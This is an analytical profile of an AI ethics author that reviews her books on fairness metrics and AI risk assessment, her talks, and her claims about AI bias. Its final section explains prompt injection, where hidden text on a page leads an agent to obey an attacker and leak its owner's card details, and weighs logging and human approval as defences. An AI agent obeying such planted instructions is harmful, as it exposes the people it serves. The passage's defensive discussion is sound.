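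Duke's framework is a set of checks for each stage of building a model, from defining the problem to deploying it. A company that wanted software to sort job applications, for example, would first decide what the software was for and who could be harmed by it. At the next stage, where Amazon's hiring tool went wrong, the team would document its training data, including where the old applications came from and whom they left out.

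Next the team would measure fairness, and the result can depend on the metric. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 30 men, 28 of them qualified, and 20 women, all of them qualified. Women are shortlisted at a lower rate than men overall, 20 per cent against 30, but at a higher rate among qualified applicants, 80 per cent against 70. Someone has to decide which comparison matters for this job before anyone can call the tool fair or unfair.

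Safety evaluation comes after that. Duke tells developers to identify the harms each task could cause and test for them, much as the LaMDA team had done with its list of safety objectives. People also review the system's work, and the team explains how the model reaches its results before deciding whether to release it.

Little of this was new in 2023. Duke had been recommending model cards, a standard form of documentation, since 2020. The book is useful because it organizes such practices for readers who have not worked in a large research laboratory.

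### Responsible AI in Practice

Duke's second book, *Responsible AI in Practice* (Duke and Giudici, 2025), is more mathematical than the first. Duke and Giudici wrote it mainly for auditors, governance teams, students and engineers. Paolo Giudici is a professor of statistics at the University of Pavia in Italy. Apress published the book on 24 January 2025.

At its centre is a method of risk assessment called SAFE-HAI, short for "Safe Human-centered AI". It covers seven areas, which the authors divide into two groups:

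- Technical risks, inside the organisation: accuracy, robustness and security, and explainability.
- Ethical risks, outside it: fairness and human rights, privacy, sustainability, and human-centred AI.

Pilkevich listed nearly the same seven principles when she interviewed Duke, ending with "human in the loop". The publisher's description lists eight because it adds governance, which the book covers in separate chapters.

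Duke and Giudici measure these risks with several statistics, including the area under the curve (AUC). If a model predicts which borrowers will default, its AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

AUC works for outcomes that either happen or don't. Rank Graduation Accuracy extends the idea to amounts, such as how much money a lender loses on each loan. It relies on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to study inequality. To draw one, they put people in order from poorest to richest and plot the running share of total income. Rank Graduation Accuracy compares three such curves of the actual losses. In L the losses run from smallest to largest, in D from largest to smallest, and in C in the order the model predicted, starting with the lowest. The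 formula is:

Rank Graduation Accuracy = (area between D and C) ÷ (area between D and L)

For three loans with losses of £1,000, £2,000 and £7,000, the running shares are 10, 30 and 100 per cent for L, and 70, 90 and 100 for D. If the model swaps the two small losses but correctly puts the £7,000 loan last, C is 20, 30 and 100. The gaps between D and C add up to 110, and those between D and L to 120, so the model scores 110 ÷ 120, or about 0.92. If it had instead ranked the £7,000 loan as the safest and put the other two in the right order, it would have scored about 0.08. A mistake about a large loss lowers the score far more than a mistake about small ones, which is what a lender would want.

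A third tool, Shapley values, helps with explainability. It divides a prediction among the model's inputs, such as income and postcode, according to the average difference each makes when added to the others. An auditor could use it to find that a mortgage decision depended mostly on postcode, one of the harms Duke had described in 2021.

The statistical core probably comes from Giudici. He and Emanuela Raffinetti had already proposed measures based on Lorenz curves for sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in finance* (2023), whose title contains the same acronym. Duke's contribution is harder to identify, though the human-centred and governance parts are closest to her earlier work.

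Governance is the main addition to the first book. Duke and Giudici provide a classification of risks with a scoring guide, so that an organisation can record which risks it has found and how serious they are. They also explain how to follow the EU AI Act and the voluntary guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, and finish by applying SAFE-HAI to a real case. An auditor can use a metric to find that a bank's model ranks borrowers badly, but governance rules have to settle in advance who should have the authority to withdraw it.

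### How the books have been received

Duke's speaker agencies cite no reviews of either book, but they do cite university teaching. According to International Women's Day's *Book IWD Speaker*, a directory entry that Duke or her agency supplied, several international universities have adopted the first book and the University of Pavia uses it as a reading. Pavia, the only university named, is where her co-author teaches, and a course run by a colleague is weaker evidence of wide influence than one at a university with no connection to her.

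The publisher calls Duke's second book the first practical book on AI risk assessment and management. The speaker agency JLA repeats this as fact, and NMP Live, another agency, writes that the book is "recognised as" the first, without saying by whom. The claim is hard to accept because Patrick Hall, James Curtis and Parul Pandey had already published *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, a practical guide with code and a chapter on risk management, in 2023.

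### Talks, teaching and advice

Speaking is the best-documented part of Duke's work since she left Google. SpeakerHub lists ten talks between March 2024 and March 2025, in cities including London, San Jose, Oslo and Dubai. Event organisers or the press confirm some of her appearances, but the only source for others is her own profile.

The University of Birmingham reported that more than 200 people attended her lecture at its business school. Ulster University advertised a live podcast interview with her in Belfast on 21 February, almost certainly in 2024, as part of the Northern Ireland Science Festival. In June 2024 she spoke on the main stage of the Moldova Digital Summit in Chișinău about using AI responsibly within an ethical and legal framework, according to Electronics Media's *Moldova Digital Summit 2024* (2024). The summit had over 3,000 attendees and more than 124 speakers.

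Duke spoke at the Digital Almaty forum in Kazakhstan, which opened on 31 January 2025. Astana Hub (2025) quoted her as saying that society had not yet fully received AI's benefits, including better healthcare, crisis response and help for people with disabilities. She also named the risks of inequality, privacy breaches, biased algorithms and threats to national security. The Astana Times' *Digital Almaty 2025 Explores AI Transformations, Business Growth* (2025) printed a shorter version of her remarks. On her panel, Kazakhstan's vice minister of internal affairs argued for ending online anonymity to deter fraud. That proposal would reduce privacy, one of the concerns Duke had raised, but neither account records an exchange between them about it.

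These two events may also explain why SpeakerHub lists the governments of Moldova and Kazakhstan among her clients, and why several agencies write that she advises governments. JLA says she advises on policy, AI strategy and AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. Government ministries organised both summits, so "client" may mean only that a ministry booked her to speak. Neither Electronics Media nor Astana Hub describes her as an adviser to its country's government. She may well have advised governments privately, but the public evidence for this comes from people who sell her services.

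The law firm Dentons appears in SpeakerHub's list of Duke's talks and gave NMP Live a testimonial about what it had learned about diverse data. This is good evidence that she spoke to the firm, but it doesn't show whether the firm changed how it uses AI. JLA lists her fee for a talk as £5,000 to £10,000.

Teaching seems to be a smaller part of Duke's work. Her Maven profile lists no available courses, though visitors can sign up for news of future ones. She told Pilkevich that she also had a Responsible AI course on another site, the GenAI Academy.

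### What happened to Bedrock AI

Duke planned Bedrock AI as a commercial counterpart to Diverse AI. While she was still writing her second book, Great British Speakers reported that she was working on the company's launch. By the Almaty forum, hosts were introducing her as its founder. The fullest description comes from International Women's Day, which calls it a products and services company that would do research, develop AI models and build tools for Responsible AI, with communities taking part in the research.

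Other descriptions don't match this one. Speakers Associates calls Bedrock AI an advisory and product company, and promotes Duke as someone who can advise on governance without selling clients a model. A firm that developed its own models would have an interest in selling them. None of the biographies names a product, a customer or another member of staff.

The newer profiles suggest that Duke has at least stopped promoting Bedrock AI. Maven, JLA and NMP Live mention only Diverse AI, as did Pilkevich in 2026. So does eCommerce Expo, a London trade fair that listed her as a speaker for September 2026. A few agencies, including F4 Group, still name her as Bedrock AI's chief executive in text that is otherwise up to date. But agencies copy from one another and seldom delete a title, so the omissions are better evidence. Bedrock AI probably never became a substantial business, and there is no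 public sign that it is trading now.

### From "baby steps" to a "half-baked product"

In 2023 Duke told Verdict that businesses lagged behind the research community in understanding how to use AI responsibly. She treated biased AI as a problem they could solve by catching up, and suggested "baby steps". Companies could train models partly on synthetic data, publish their data sets in a public directory, and test each product against bias benchmarks suited to its likely uses. Her tone was fairly optimistic. Verdict quoted her book, in which she wrote that AI is "not 100% evil" and has many benefits.

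The third proposal is the most practical, because a general test can miss a fault that matters in one setting. Publishing data is harder, because a hospital cannot make patient records public and a company may not own the rights to all its training data. Documenting the data carefully would give outsiders some of the same information with less risk.

By early 2024, when she spoke to The Record about the cost of diverse data, she was putting more weight on money. She also warned against blaming only large technology firms when start-ups were launching models almost daily. By the 2026 podcast, profit had become her main explanation. She told Pilkevich that bias harms a limited number of people and hardly affects the customer base, so companies racing to release products give it no priority. Her example was Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing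 the label.

She had also become less sure that anyone knew the remedy. In 2023 her view was that researchers understood the problem and companies were slow to learn from them. In 2026 she said there was still not enough research and that nobody quite knew how to fix bias in generative AI. She recalled that Google's Gemini had produced a picture of a Black man when asked about the first pope. She thought the developers had created one bias while trying to reduce another. This example supports her new position better than an appeal to the profit motive does, since Google had plainly tried to fix the problem and still got it wrong.

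Duke called the result a "half-baked product". She argued that a manufacturer cannot sell a laptop until it meets certain standards, but AI companies release software that has passed no comparable test and build it into programs people already use. She overstated the case when she said that AI had no regulation or standards, since her own second book explains how to comply with some. Earlier in the episode she had said, more accurately, that only parts of the EU AI Act were in force and that it kept changing. The Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

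Duke recommends AI to companies for scheduling, meeting notes and summaries, and tells executives to learn about it before they buy it. She is warier of letting it write and think for people, and told Pilkevich that an MIT study had found a 45 per cent decline in cognition among heavy ChatGPT users. She seems to have meant *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, which recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with and without AI. Lower brain activity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability, so the study doesn't support her claim of a decline in cognition.

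### Has bias improved by only 5 per cent?

Duke's best-known statistic has a similar weakness. The description of Pilkevich's episode states as fact that bias in AI has improved by less than 5 per cent despite years of awareness. Pilkevich raised the figure as something Duke had recently said in public, and Duke answered without giving a source.

An earlier version appears in the interview with The Record. Asked whether anything had changed since NIST tested facial recognition in 2019, Duke said that awareness had grown, but that any other change was "not more than 5%, and it's not measurable". The number was therefore her own impression about facial recognition. Two years later it had become a statistic about AI in general, without the qualification that it couldn't be measured.

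Progress in facial recognition can be measured. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces, and it has kept testing new algorithms since, so anyone can compare the error rates. Duke did not make that comparison but moved on to Amazon's hiring tool and a 2023 incident in which the company's voice assistant, Alexa, failed to recognise a women's World Cup match. Both are real examples of bias, but two incidents five years apart cannot show how fast the technology is improving.

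A single percentage makes little sense for AI as a whole. Researchers often study bias without defining it, and two reasonable measures gave opposite answers in the job application example above. Google's GLaM had also looked fair on one bias test but showed stereotypes on another.

Recent evidence supports the more modest claim that bias persists. The research firm AIMultiple gave 114 models a question about two travellers in which the text offered no grounds for suspecting either, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. Only 31 models gave that answer in all five runs, while 73 picked one of the travellers every time. In another question, two suspects differed only in the ethnicity their names implied, and 49 models consistently declined to choose while 41 consistently named a suspect. These counts show that many models accuse people without evidence, but not how often they chose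 the same ethnic group. Without equivalent results for older models, the counts also cannot show a trend.

In August 2026, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, made an argument close to Duke's. *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* uses the example of a company whose widely used hiring software has led to allegations of discrimination, which the company denies. The article concludes that technical fixes are not enough, because people decide what safeguards a system has and how to respond when it harms someone. This supports Duke's emphasis on incentives, but the article adds no measurements, and there are still none to support the 5 per cent figure.

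### How much autonomy agents should have

An AI agent takes actions, such as browsing or sending messages, to reach a goal someone has given it. Duke told Pilkevich that companies should never give an agent complete autonomy. She said, again without giving a source, that generative AI was already uncontrollable about 70 per cent of the time, and that agents magnify the problem because they act on their output.

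One reason she gave was that without a log of which websites an agent visited and what it decided there, its owner cannot find out how it reached a result. Another was that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The text can be white on a white page, so a person doesn't see it, but the agent reads it and may obey. An agent that books travel or answers email may hold its owner's card details and addresses, which the attacker could then obtain.

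A log helps only if someone reads it, and by then an injected command may already have made the agent send out the card details. Asking a person to approve payments and outgoing messages would prevent more of the damage, though the agent would save less time. Duke's rule allows this, since she objects to complete autonomy.

Her examples are less developed than her reasoning. She mentioned recent problems with people's data involving an agent called OpenClaw, but described no specific case. She also cited Klarna, the Swedish payments company. By her account, it replaced many staff with AI and then hired people again because the software could not take over customer service.

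As Duke tells it, Klarna's reversal is a reason to test AI on a job before handing the job over. One company's experience with customer service is weak evidence about other work, so she goes further than her evidence when she calls agents in general "half-baked". Her security argument is stronger because even an agent that follows instructions well can still follow an attacker's.
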